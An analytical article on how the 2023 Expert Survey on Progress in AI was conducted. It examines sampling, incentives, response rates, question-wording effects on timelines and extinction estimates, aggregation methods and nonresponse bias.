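# How the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI was carried out: sampling, question wording and nonresponse

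## Who was invited and how many answered

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) asked AI researchers when they expect machines to reach various abilities and what they expect to follow. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it in October 2023 with collaborators at the universities of Bonn and Oxford, and 2,778 researchers answered. It received funding from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two grant-makers that also support work on the risks of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account. A preprint with the same title (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), released almost two years earlier, lists only Open Philanthropy as a funder.

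The survey is known mostly for three results. The combined answers give a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive by 2047, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They give a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116, meaning that people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent put a 5% chance on HLMI having an "extremely bad" long-run effect on humanity, for which the questionnaire's example was human extinction.

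### Four editions

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the survey four times, with nearly identical questions. The 2016 edition went to authors at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2022 edition, open from June 12 to August 3, went to a random half of the people who had published at the same two conferences in 2021, because AI Impacts split the addresses equally with another survey. It drew 738 responses. The 2023 edition covered six venues and went to every author whose address the team could find.

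There is also a 2024 edition, but its results still appear to be unpublished in December 2026, so the newest published figures in the series are three years old. Grace wrote in July 2025 that the results should be out soon, in reply to AlexChalk's question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). She again described them as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which she wrote to defend the method just after the 2023 paper came out in a journal. An April 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), still takes its survey date for HLMI from the 2023 edition.

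### The list of authors

AI Impacts defined AI experts as people who had published in 2022 at any of six venues. Five of the six are conferences, because that is where machine-learning researchers mainly publish.

- NeurIPS (Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (International Conference on Learning Representations) are the leading conferences in machine learning.
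- AAAI (the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence) and IJCAI (International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence) take in a wider range of AI topics. AI Impacts notes that researchers often rank them slightly lower, as "tier 1.5".
- JMLR (Journal of Machine Learning Research) is the field's top journal.

The team collected about 21,800 names from these venues. It looked for e-mail addresses in the papers themselves, in other AI papers and elsewhere, and found 20,066 (92%). AI Impacts invited everyone whose address it found, so it neither drew a random sample nor chose respondents by reputation. Each invitation carried a private link, so people could not volunteer through a link shared on social media. This approach is a strength, since many surveys of "experts" have no list of invitees to show.

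The rule covers more people than the word "expert" might suggest, though. Every co-author counts equally, whether a doctoral student with a first paper, a collaborator from another discipline or the head of a large laboratory. The 2,778 respondents had spent a median of five years in the area of AI they had worked in longest.

The list leaves out many people who know a lot about AI, such as engineers at companies that publish little. Researchers in language, vision and robotics have their own conferences, and they were not invited unless they had also published at one of the six venues. These groups can be large. A 2022 survey of computational linguists, which Grace and colleagues cite, had a target population of 6,323. The list also misses people who entered the field because of ChatGPT, since nearly all papers that appeared in 2022 predate its release at the end of that November.

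Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, has objected that the list leaves out FAccT (the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society). People who study the social effects of AI publish there, and much of the questionnaire is about those effects.

No direct test of this objection exists. The nearest thing is a comparison that Grace and colleagues made for another purpose. Between 2022 and 2023 the 50% date for HLMI had moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047, while the number of venues had gone from two to six. If authors at the four added venues simply expected HLMI sooner, some of the 13 years would reflect a new audience and no change of mind. So the team compared people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with people who had published only at the added venues:

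| Milestone | Gap between the two groups' 50% dates |
|---|---|
| HLMI | 0.2 years |
| FAOL | 6.3 years |
| Beating professional testers at all Atari games | 4.5 years |
| Telephone banking | 1.3 years |
| Each of the other 34 milestones | under 7 months |

The change of venues does not explain the earlier dates. The FAOL gap looks large partly because the forecast was 93 years away, and people from the added venues were only about 42% of those who opened the survey. They could have moved the combined FAOL date by perhaps three years, but the date moved 48 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

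It would be a stretch to use the same comparison against Mitchell. All six venues publish mostly technical work, so agreement among them is no guide to what authors at FAccT would have answered. The published comparison also covers only dates, with no breakdown by venue for the questions about harm. (The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in 2022 as well, with two venues, which is some indirect reassurance about the four that joined.)

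Including FAccT and AIES would not have changed the survey's median of 5% for the chance of an extremely bad outcome, because both conferences are small next to NeurIPS. Suppose they had added 1,000 names, 15% of those people had answered, and all 150 had put the chance below 5%. The new median would fall at roughly the 47th percentile of the actual responses. It would still be 5%, because only 42% of actual respondents gave a lower figure.

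But Mitchell's point holds even if including specialists in AI's social effects would not have changed the headline number. ESPAI doesn't show what those specialists expect, and mixing a few of them in with 2,700 other authors would not have helped much. Learning their views would have required a separate sample. The survey measures the opinions of people who publish technical AI research, and its results on inequality or misinformation are best quoted with that description.

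### Three weeks in October

The team preregistered the survey, publicly filing its plan and intended analysis in advance, and the ethics committee of the University of Bonn approved the project. The team then tested paying people to take part. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the project's method page, the team put all 20,066 addresses in random order, then assigned the first 1,003 to a pilot group to be paid $50 for taking part and the next 1,003 to an unpaid pilot group.

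The team sent an advance notice inviting questions to the two pilot groups on October 5 and to everyone else on October 10. It sent the pilot groups their invitations on October 11 and a reminder on October 13. By October 15 the paid group had responded at a "substantially" higher rate, according to Grace and colleagues, and the team decided to pay everyone, including the people it had first offered nothing.

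The paper, the preprint and the method page don't report the two response rates, so it is unclear how much higher the rate was with payment. Because the pilot was randomised, these figures would help readers judge how much the $50 reward increased participation. The comparison would still be limited to the pilot's four days, because the unpaid group could then claim the reward too.

The remaining 18,000 or so invitations went out on October 15, with reminders on October 17, 20, 22 and 23. The pilot groups received five reminders in all. The survey closed on October 24, so most people had nine days to respond. The e-mails described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". This vague wording was meant to keep people's opinions about AI from affecting whether they took part.

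The survey offered respondents a generous $50, or nearly $190 an hour for the median respondent, who needed an estimated 16 minutes. Depending on their country, people could take it as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity, and in some countries a donation was the only option. AI Impacts puts the cost at around $100,000. Reminders probably also raised the response rate considerably. By Grace's rough account, 8–9% of recipients responded to the various versions of the invitation in 2022, and repeated reminders raised that to about 17%.

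### Counting the answers

Of the 20,066 e-mails, 1,607 bounced or failed, which left 18,459 working addresses. From these, 3,270 people opened the survey; 492 answered nothing and 2,778 answered at least one question. Qualtrics, the survey software, labeled 2,650 people as "finished", which AI Impacts takes to mean that they saw the last question. Someone who skipped questions could still count as having finished.

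The largest loss by far was the roughly 15,200 people with working addresses who never opened the survey. Another 620 opened it but left, either immediately or partway through.

The reported response rate is 15%. It depends on a choice about whom to count, as any response rate does:

| Who counts as having answered | Out of whom | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answered at least one question (2,778) | Working addresses (18,459) | 15.0% |
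| Answered at least one question (2,778) | All addresses e-mailed (20,066) | 13.8% |
| Answered at least one question (2,778) | All names collected (about 21,800) | 12.7% |
| Finished (2,650) | Working addresses (18,459) | 14.4% |

All of these figures are legitimate. Leaving out dead addresses makes sense, because a person whose invitation bounced did not turn it down. The same reasoning applies to people whose invitations went to a spam folder, but nobody can count them. The 12.7% figure is better for showing what share of all 2022 authors at the six venues have their opinions in the data. The highest and lowest figures differ by a little over two percentage points, so insisting on the lowest adds little to a criticism of the survey.

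Whether the response rate counts everyone who started the survey or only those who finished matters more when comparing years. If everyone who started is counted, the rate fell slightly in 2023 from the 17% that Grace and colleagues report for 2022. If only finishers are counted, it rose from about 12% to 14.4%, because only 73% of the people who started in 2022 finished (536 of 738), compared with 95% in 2023.

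ESPAI's 15% response rate is good by the organisers' main benchmark, but that benchmark is weak. It comes from a 2003 industry white paper on online surveys, in which Hamilton found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys and suggested that surveys sent to more than 20,000 people should expect about 10%. The white paper is twenty years older than ESPAI, and people's inboxes looked very different then. ESPAI also only just qualifies for the largest size class, with 20,066 addresses e-mailed, and falls short of it if only working addresses are counted, as they are in the 15% figure. Grace and colleagues also cite a survey of life scientists from 2009 with a response rate of 15.7%, which is a closer comparison but still old.

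Other surveys of AI researchers are a better comparison, and Grace and colleagues give figures for two. A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues went to 2,652 people who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, and 524 (20%) took part. The 2022 survey of computational linguists got 327 participants from a target population of 6,323 (5%). AI Impacts also compares ESPAI with a larger survey that recruited participants in a similar way, published in 2025 by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London, which had a response rate of 4%.

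Compared with these rates, 15% is respectable for a survey of this size, though Zhang and colleagues got a higher rate from a much shorter list drawn from two of the same conferences. The remaining 15,681 people with working addresses did not answer any questions.

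## How questions were assigned, worded and combined

The survey software showed each respondent only a random selection of the questions, because the team had more questions than people would be willing to answer. Most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents, and the team showed the questions it considered more important to more people.

The survey software assigned each respondent one format for all questions about when AI would reach a milestone, so that respondents wouldn't get confused by switching. Half got the fixed-years framing, in which they received three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and stated the probability that AI would reach the milestone by each. The other half got the fixed-probabilities framing, in which they received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and stated how many years it would take for the chance of reaching the milestone to rise to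 each level.

She then forecasts either HLMI or FAOL. More people were asked about HLMI, which has 1,714 usable answers, compared with 774 for FAOL. She also forecasts four of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or fine-tuning an open-source language model. Each task received around 250 estimates. She makes five forecasts of three numbers each if she is in the HLMI group, and ten if she is in the FAOL group, which answers five questions about single occupations before the one about all occupations. Everyone answers a question about the overall impact of HLMI and, near the end, one of three questions about human extinction.

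A question can have 655 answers in a survey of 2,778 people because the software chose at random who would see it and never showed it to the other 2,000 or so. Those 655 people therefore represent the respondents as a whole, with somewhat more noise. On a yes-or-no split near 50%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points for 655 answers and 6 points for the 250 on a typical task.

### Two ways to ask for a date

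The two date formats should give the same forecast, but they don't. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years can say so in either one. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a report that AI Impacts published on its website, tabulated the raw answers for HLMI:

| Format | What the respondent receives | Median answers |
|---|---|---|
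| Fixed probabilities | 10%, 50%, 90% | 5, 20 and 50 years |
| Fixed years | 10, 20, 40 years | 10%, 30% and 50% |

Respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked for the chance at fixed horizons gave a median of only 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years. Grace and colleagues combined the answers within each half and got a 50% date 17 years away for the fixed-probabilities half (n = 875) and 34 years away for the fixed-years half (n = 837). The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022, and it also appears for nearer milestones. For the automation of retail sales jobs, the median respondent in the fixed-years half gave a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of the other half put their 50% date at 2043 or earlier.

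The team does not know which format is more accurate, so it weights them equally. The published date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between roughly 2040 from one format and roughly 2057 from the other. That gap is much wider than the sampling error, and a larger survey would not shrink it.

The fixed-years version of the HLMI question ends at 40 years, while the other questions end at 50. This began as a mistake in an earlier edition, and the team kept it to keep results comparable across years. It probably does little harm to the HLMI forecast, but it prevents a direct comparison of the raw fixed-years answers on HLMI and FAOL at the longest horizon.

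### Tasks or occupations

The choice between HLMI and FAOL makes an even larger difference than the date format:

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | "for any occupation, machines could be built" to do it better and more cheaply |
| Exclusions | Aspects where being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as jury service | The same |
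| Feasibility or use | "Think feasibility, not adoption" | The same |
| Assumption about science | No "major negative disruption" | None |
| Questions just before | None on occupations | Truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher, and a job the respondent expects to be among the last |
| 10% date | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% date | 2047 | 2116 |

The 50% date for FAOL is 69 years later than the one for HLMI, although on a plain reading FAOL should come at the same time or earlier. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and FAOL requires only that such machines "could be built".

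*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 edition, also reported a much later 50% date for FAOL (122 years away) than for HLMI. The 40-year slip can't explain the gap, because it did not affect the fixed-probabilities half, where the median answer for even odds was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possible explanations. One is that only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues undisrupted, so the FAOL group could allow for a war or some other collapse in research. This difference probably explains little of the gap. Adamczewski calculated, using the published method, that the chance of HLMI reaches 50% in 2047, while the chance of FAOL reaches only 20% in 2051. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the proviso could explain the gap only if respondents expected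 disruption to block that event in about three of every five cases where it would otherwise have arrived by mid-century.

The series of questions on single occupations is a more promising explanation for the gap. Someone who has just thought about surgeons, and then tried to name one of the last jobs to be automated, has some hard cases in mind. The published dates fit this explanation. The FAOL group's 50% dates for surgeons and for AI researchers were later than the HLMI group's date for every task, so the gap appears before the question about all occupations.

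People may also understand "occupation" as more than a bundle of tasks. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest two more possibilities, based on their experience of testing questions. Respondents may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks, or they may forecast when employers will adopt the machines, despite the instruction not to.

The data can't separate these explanations, because the definition, the proviso and the preceding questions all differed between the two groups. A future edition could easily measure the effect of the proviso, or of the questions on single occupations, by dropping one or the other for a random half of each group.

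### Three wordings for extinction

Each respondent who reached the end of the survey received one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differ in the cause they name and in whether they set a time limit. AI Impacts gives the medians and means, and Grace and colleagues give the share of answers at 10% or above:

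| Cause | Time limit | n | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | Next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The median estimate for extinction from losing control of AI systems was twice as high as the median for extinction from AI advances of any kind. Losing control is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall.

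The doubling of the median exaggerates the difference between the groups. People mostly answer in round numbers, so the median is usually either 5% or 10%, and it jumps to 10% once more than half of a group gives 10% or more. Here that share was 51% in one group and 47% in the other. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a difference of 4 points about one time in ten. The 3.2-point difference between the means is harder to attribute to chance, so the wording probably had a modest effect, perhaps because naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine.

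Different people answered the two questions, so the result doesn't show that any individual contradicted themselves. Given the result, though, subtracting one figure from another isn't a valid way to work out, for instance, how much of the risk researchers attribute to loss of control.

The question on the overall impact of HLMI allows a comparison of answers from the same people, because everyone had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. These numbers are clearly lower than those from the extinction questions. If anything, they should be higher, because this question assumes that HLMI arrives and "extremely bad" ought to include everything in the extinction questions. Some respondents may think that AI short of HLMI could be just as deadly, or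 that disempowerment need not be extremely bad, but it seems likelier that dividing 100% among five outcomes produced smaller numbers. The median, 5%, varied much less than the mean across all these versions.

All four questions ask for a percentage, though, and there is evidence that this affects the answers. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger and colleagues asked American college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, they first showed people examples of low probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, lower by nearly six orders of magnitude. The follow-up both changed the answer format and added the examples, so it is unclear which of them lowered the median.

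Katja Grace replies to this in the AI Impacts FAQ. She argues that a person whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or far more, and it is hard to believe that they all meant something minuscule. She adds that the effect is surprising, that to her knowledge it has appeared only once, and that nobody has shown the "1 in X" answers to be more reliable. People who had thought a lot about the social impacts of such machines had presumably met examples of small risks, yet their answers were similar or somewhat higher.

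Her argument about whole numbers is the weakest of these. The college graduates' median for extinction from any cause was 5% when the question asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when it used the "1 in X" format, so people can evidently answer 5% without holding a stable view near it. Her point about the rest of the distribution is better, and AI researchers are more used to probabilities than the general public. But people who worry about a risk also tend to think about it more, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, so the answers of those who had thought a lot are weak evidence either way. The 2023 survey's 5% holds up across several wordings of a percentage question, but the survey did not use the "1 in X" format, so we don't know how AI researchers would answer in odds.

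### From three numbers to one curve

To combine the forecasts, the team first fits a curve to each respondent's three points, giving a probability for every future year. The curve is a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters, shape and scale. The team chooses the parameters that minimise the squared differences between the curve and the three stated probabilities. It then takes the plain average of all the curves for each year. The 50% date is the year in which that average crosses 50%.

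This is not the average of people's own 50% dates. Suppose there are only two respondents, each with an exponential curve (a gamma with shape 1). Ana's median is 10 years, so her probability after *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/10). Ben's median is 100 years, so his is 1 − 2^(−*t*/100).

| Years from now | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 7% | 28% |
| 26 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 50% | 75% |
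| 232 | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The averaged curve reaches 50% at about 26 years, which is neither Ana's median nor Ben's. The average of their medians is 55 years. Early on, nearly all of the combined probability comes from Ana's forecast. After a century her forecast is already close to 100%, so the rest of the curve's rise depends on Ben's.

Averaging the years instead would fail on the real data, because some people answered "never", which the team recorded as 100,000,000 years. In the fixed-probabilities half of the FAOL group, the mean number of years until a 10% chance was about 508,000, while the median was 40. Two "never" answers would be enough to produce that mean. When the team averaged probabilities, a person who said "never" contributed a probability close to zero in every relevant year, and Grace and colleagues report that the exact number used for "never" made no difference.

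The fitted curves also fill in years that nobody gave an opinion on. This matters most for FAOL. The fixed-years half gave no probabilities for dates more than 50 years away, and their median probability at 50 years was 10%. The published 50% date is 93 years away. For that half, the whole forecast after 2073 comes from the shape of the gamma curve.

Before fitting, the team cleaned 17,793 forecasts from 2,752 people. It converted calendar years into years from 2023, so "2033" became 10. It removed 568 incomplete forecasts, 116 without a usable number, and 555 in which the probability fell over time, which is impossible because an event that has happened by 2033 has also happened by 2043.

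The researchers excluded another 117 forecasts because the three probabilities added up to 100% and the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. These people had probably divided 100% among three periods instead of giving a running total. The rule misses anyone who misread the question in this way but never gave falling probabilities. For example, someone who wrote 20%, 30% and 50% but meant running totals of 20%, 50% and 100% would stay in the data and look more sceptical than they are. This may account for a small part of the later dates in the fixed-years half, though the paper gives no estimate of how many such people there were.

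The paper gives inconsistent counts of these exclusions and doesn't explain the differences. One passage in its appendix reports falling probabilities from 206 participants, another from 196. The number of people who had answers removed under the 100% rule is 67 in one place and 7 in the other. The removed forecasts make up under 8% of the total, so these discrepancies can hardly change the forecast dates. The anonymised data are public, so anyone can recount the exclusions.

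### A second analysis of the same answers

In a December 2024 report, Tom Adamczewski tested how much the results depend on these choices. He rewrote the analysis from scratch because using the old code meant running notebooks in a particular, undocumented order. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommends the report, and the group plans to use his code for future editions of the survey.

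Adamczewski began with the curves fitted to the forecasts. A gamma distribution has two parameters and can't generally pass through three points, and he found the fit extremely poor for more than 15% of the forecasts. One respondent gave a 90% probability for a date 150 years away, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma with flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly, but this barely changed the combined forecast.

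His other two numerical changes mattered more. He took the median of the respondents' probabilities for each year instead of the mean, and he pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, treating them as two phrasings of one question.

| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published method, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Published method, FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
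| Adamczewski, HLMI and FAOL pooled | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the published method puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2110, six years before the date in the paper.)

The move from 2047 to 2073 comes almost entirely from pooling HLMI and FAOL answers. When Adamczewski kept the two apart, his method gave 50% dates very close to the published ones. Taking the median mainly affects the ends of the curve. Under the published method, a minority who consider FAOL very unlikely keep the average below 80% until 2843. The median doesn't depend on how extreme a minority's answers are, so the curve starts later and finishes sooner. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, and he calls the mean reasonable.

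He is moderately confident about the pooling. He argues that readers will remember one date whatever the paper prints, and that they now pick the earlier one. Of the 20 articles he looked at that cite the preprint, seven mention HLMI or FAOL. Six of those give only the HLMI result, and one gives both. He also points out that the team already pools the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers without knowing which to trust. That is a fair point about consistency, but the date formats differ only in how people state an answer, whereas respondents may think of tasks and occupations as different things. If they do, 2073 is not a forecast of either. The 2073 date also depends on the choice to weight the two equally.

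The published charts show a narrow band around the combined curve, which represents uncertainty about the average, not the range of opinion. Adamczewski instead plots the middle half of respondents, whose probabilities run from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. This is the change he is most confident about, and it involves no new date. On FAOL alone, the answers for 2080 and 2100 form one large cluster near zero and another near 100%.

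## What is known about those who did not answer

The 85% of people who did not answer distort the results only to the extent that their answers would have differed from the ones the team received. For an average, or for the share of people who hold some view, the error is:

bias = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' average − nonrespondents' average)

In the 2023 survey, 38% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on HLMI having an extremely bad effect. If only 28% of nonrespondents would have done so, the true share among everyone contacted is 29.5%, and the survey result is too high by 8.5 percentage points (the 85% nonresponse rate times the 10-point difference). If 38% of nonrespondents would also have done so, there is no bias, whatever the response rate.

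A response rate of 15% allows for a large bias but is not evidence of one. The true share of people who would give 10% or more could be anywhere from 6%, if no nonrespondent would have done so, to 91%, if all of them would have. Even a 60% response rate would leave a range from 23% to 63%. Narrowing the range further requires some information about the nonrespondents.

### People who opened the survey and left

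Of the people who opened the survey, 492 (15%) answered nothing. According to AI Impacts, they could have seen at most three pages of questions before the software required an answer, and only the third page mentioned human extinction. AI Impacts concludes that any bias from this group is small.

That is probably right, but the margin is smaller than it sounds. Of the 2,704 people who answered the question on HLMI's overall impact, 57.8% gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%. If another 492 people had all given a lower chance, the share would fall to 49% and the median would drop below 5%. But the median would stay where it is if only about 35 of the 492 had answered 5% or more, and it is hard to believe that fewer would have.

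Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last one. Grace and colleagues report that on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, excluding demographic questions, free-text questions and follow-ups. The lowest figure was 90.3%, for the question about the number of years until machines could do the job of an AI researcher. Respondents had to answer the question on HLMI's overall impact to continue.

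AI Impacts has worked out a worst case for the extinction questions. It assumes that the least worried respondents were the 5% who dropped out and another 5% who reached the extinction question at the end but skipped it. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the actual answers, which is still 5%, so item nonresponse can't explain the reported median.

AI Impacts also argues that if many researchers had stayed away because they expected questions about extinction, others would have quit when they reached those questions, and few did. This argument is less convincing, because someone who has already spent ten minutes on a survey and expects $50 for it has good reason to finish, even if the last question seems silly.

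### What the invitation gave away

The e-mails kept the topic vague and did not mention risk, but they linked to earlier editions of the survey and named some of the organisers and their institutions. Grace and colleagues accept that recipients could have looked these up or already known about the survey, which becomes more likely with each edition that makes the news. AI Impacts says the linked pages don't display extinction prominently. One was the abstract of the 2016 paper, which is entirely about dates, and the other was a long page on the 2022 results that doesn't discuss extinction until well into the text.

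In 2022, Katja Grace tested invitations sent under various combinations of the University of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute (an Oxford centre that studied threats to humanity's survival), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a Berkeley group known for its warnings about advanced AI) and AI Impacts, or under no institution at all. Response rates were similar whichever logos the invitations carried. They varied more with the listed affiliations, but in no sensible pattern. The rate was especially high for Oxford alone and especially low for Oxford together with the Future of Humanity Institute.

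Grace says that this was not a careful experiment. She sent tiny batches one after another, changed other parts of the e-mail at the same time and concentrated on whatever seemed to be working. The trial also measured only how many people replied, not what they thought, and running it more carefully would not have fixed that. A logo that attracted worried researchers and put off an equal number of sceptics would skew the answers without changing the response rate.

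AI Impacts has a better argument from the survey's history. In 2016 the group was almost unknown and the response rate was somewhat higher, but the median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 5%, the same as in 2023. If worried people had been responding because they recognised the organisers, the median should have risen as the group became better known. However, the median is not very sensitive to changes in the answers, because so many people answer exactly 5%. Between 2022 and 2023 the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, while the median stayed at 5%.

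### Respondents and nonrespondents compared

The team also looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. It recorded gender, region, the year each person started a PhD, citations, and whether the person worked in industry or academia, guessing where necessary.

Grace and colleagues report the differences on two scales. They compare some groups' share of respondents with their share of nonrespondents, and other groups' chance of responding with the average chance. Converting both into response rates, given the overall 15%, makes them easier to compare:

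| Group | Published figure | Implied response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Industry workers | 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | 10% |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | 10% |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average | 10% |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average | 13% |

According to the paper's abstract, "most groups responded at similar rates". This is a generous summary, since three of the four groups in the table responded at about two-thirds of the average rate. Some of this difference could be noise. Women made up only around one in ten of either sample, so the figure for them is probably based on a few dozen people.

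The under-represented groups mostly don't seem to hold different opinions from other respondents. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in both industry and academia. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59.0% gave those outcomes at least a 5% chance, against 57.8% of all respondents. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but there are too few of them to change the totals much. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, and their median for extinction was 10%, compared with 5% for those from North America and Europe. More replies from Asia would therefore have made respondents look more worried overall, as AI Impacts points out.

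Experience is a partial exception. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority made little difference, which is true when seniority is measured by citations. But the share giving at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes falls with years in the field, from 54.4% of those with five or more years to 51.4% at ten and 48.0% at twenty, so the median for researchers with twenty years is below 5%. The paper doesn't report the size of these groups or whether more experienced researchers were less likely to respond.

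A commenter on the results suggested weighting the answers to correct for differences in response rates, but expected the effect to be small. The published paper has no weighted results. Weighting would be worth doing, but it can correct only for the traits that the team looked up. Two European academics of the same age and citation count may disagree about whether the future of AI is a serious subject, and the team could not have learned this from public records.

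### How strong the selection would have to be

The paper's published shares can be used to calculate how much opinion would have to affect participation before the results changed. The paper does not include the figures below. Suppose people who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance were *k* times as likely to reply as everyone else. The true share of such people is then 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.62*k*).

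| *k* | True share giving at least 10% | Response rate of those people | Response rate of everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 15% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 20% | 13% |
| 2 | 23% | 24% | 12% |
| 3 | 17% | 34% | 11% |

The finding that a substantial minority of researchers see a serious risk is fairly robust to nonresponse. Even if researchers who give extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance were three times as likely to respond as the others, they would still make up one in six of those invited.

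The median of 5% is more sensitive to who replied. Of those who answered, 57.8% gave 5% or more. If people with such answers were about 1.37 times as likely to reply as people whose answer was below 5%, with response rates of 17% and 13%, their true share would be only half. Any stronger selection would put the true median under 5%. The reported median could also be too low. If people whose answer was below 10% were about 1.6 times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true median would be 10%.

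A median below 5% would be plausible. When Zhang and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers about the same five outcomes in 2019, the median for "extremely bad" was 2%.

People discussed how large *k* might be on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for a movement that has put much of its effort into AI risk. AI Impacts had posted the results there, and a commenter called lilly doubted that she could learn much from them about AI researchers in general. She argued that many researchers aren't very concerned about AI risk and that these researchers may not have opened the survey. She added that leading medical journals such as *JAMA* and *BMJ* ask for response rates above 60% or 65%, and mentioned a computer science professor whose impression of colleagues didn't match the survey results.

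Grace answered that the invitation had not been that specific about the topic. She also asked where the impression that researchers were unconcerned came from, and why it should be less biased than the survey. This is a fair question, because a professor's friends are a much worse sample than 2,778 people from a list. The journals' thresholds don't settle whether the survey is biased either, since a 60% response rate leaves a lot of room for bias.

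Another commenter estimated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, a reported 40% would really be about 20%. The commenter found a threefold difference implausible and would have been surprised even by a twofold one, because an e-mail about "progress in AI" gives people little reason to decide whether to respond based on their views on risk. The largest differences between demographic groups were around 1.5-fold. The commenter thought this was a reasonable guess for opinions too, and concluded that the real figure might be between 30% and 50%.

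The commenter is surely right that a threefold effect is unlikely, since a third of worried researchers and only a ninth of the others would have had to reply to an invitation that didn't mention risk. But that figure applies to the share who gave at least 10%, which is what the two sides were arguing about. For the median, the commenter's own guess of 1.5 is more than the 1.37 needed to bring it below 5%. Nobody has shown that selection by opinion was that strong or ran in that direction, but nobody has ruled it out.

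### People who had thought little about the subject

AI Impacts' strongest reply is that respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for human extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as for all respondents. They had answered "very little" or "a little" when asked how much thought they had given the subject, which the questionnaire illustrated with it having come up in conversation a few times. Such people are unlikely to have taken the survey because AI risk worried them.

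The answers at the other end of the scale support this. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given the subject "a great deal" of thought, and AI Impacts treats that figure as a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety. Even if all of them had given extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5% and were removed from the sample, 53% of the remaining respondents would still have given at least 5%. The median would not change, so it is not the result of an influx of people already worried about AI.

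This is much weaker evidence about people who did not respond. A researcher who has looked into AI risk and finds it overblown would not be among those who had thought little about it, so that group's median cannot be used to estimate how many such researchers declined. People who consider the whole subject silly probably haven't thought about it much, but they may be less inclined than others to open an e-mail about the future of AI, so the respondents who had thought little may underrepresent them.

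Two tables in the paper's appendix conflict on the answers of respondents who had thought more about the subject, which affects any estimate of how much selection by interest would matter. In one table, which covers the 1,113 respondents who had given the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought, 71% gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%, and 41% did so for extremely good outcomes. In the other, the medians for those who had thought more are 5% for extremely bad outcomes and 15% for extremely good ones. Both tables can't be right, because if 71% of a group answer above 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%.

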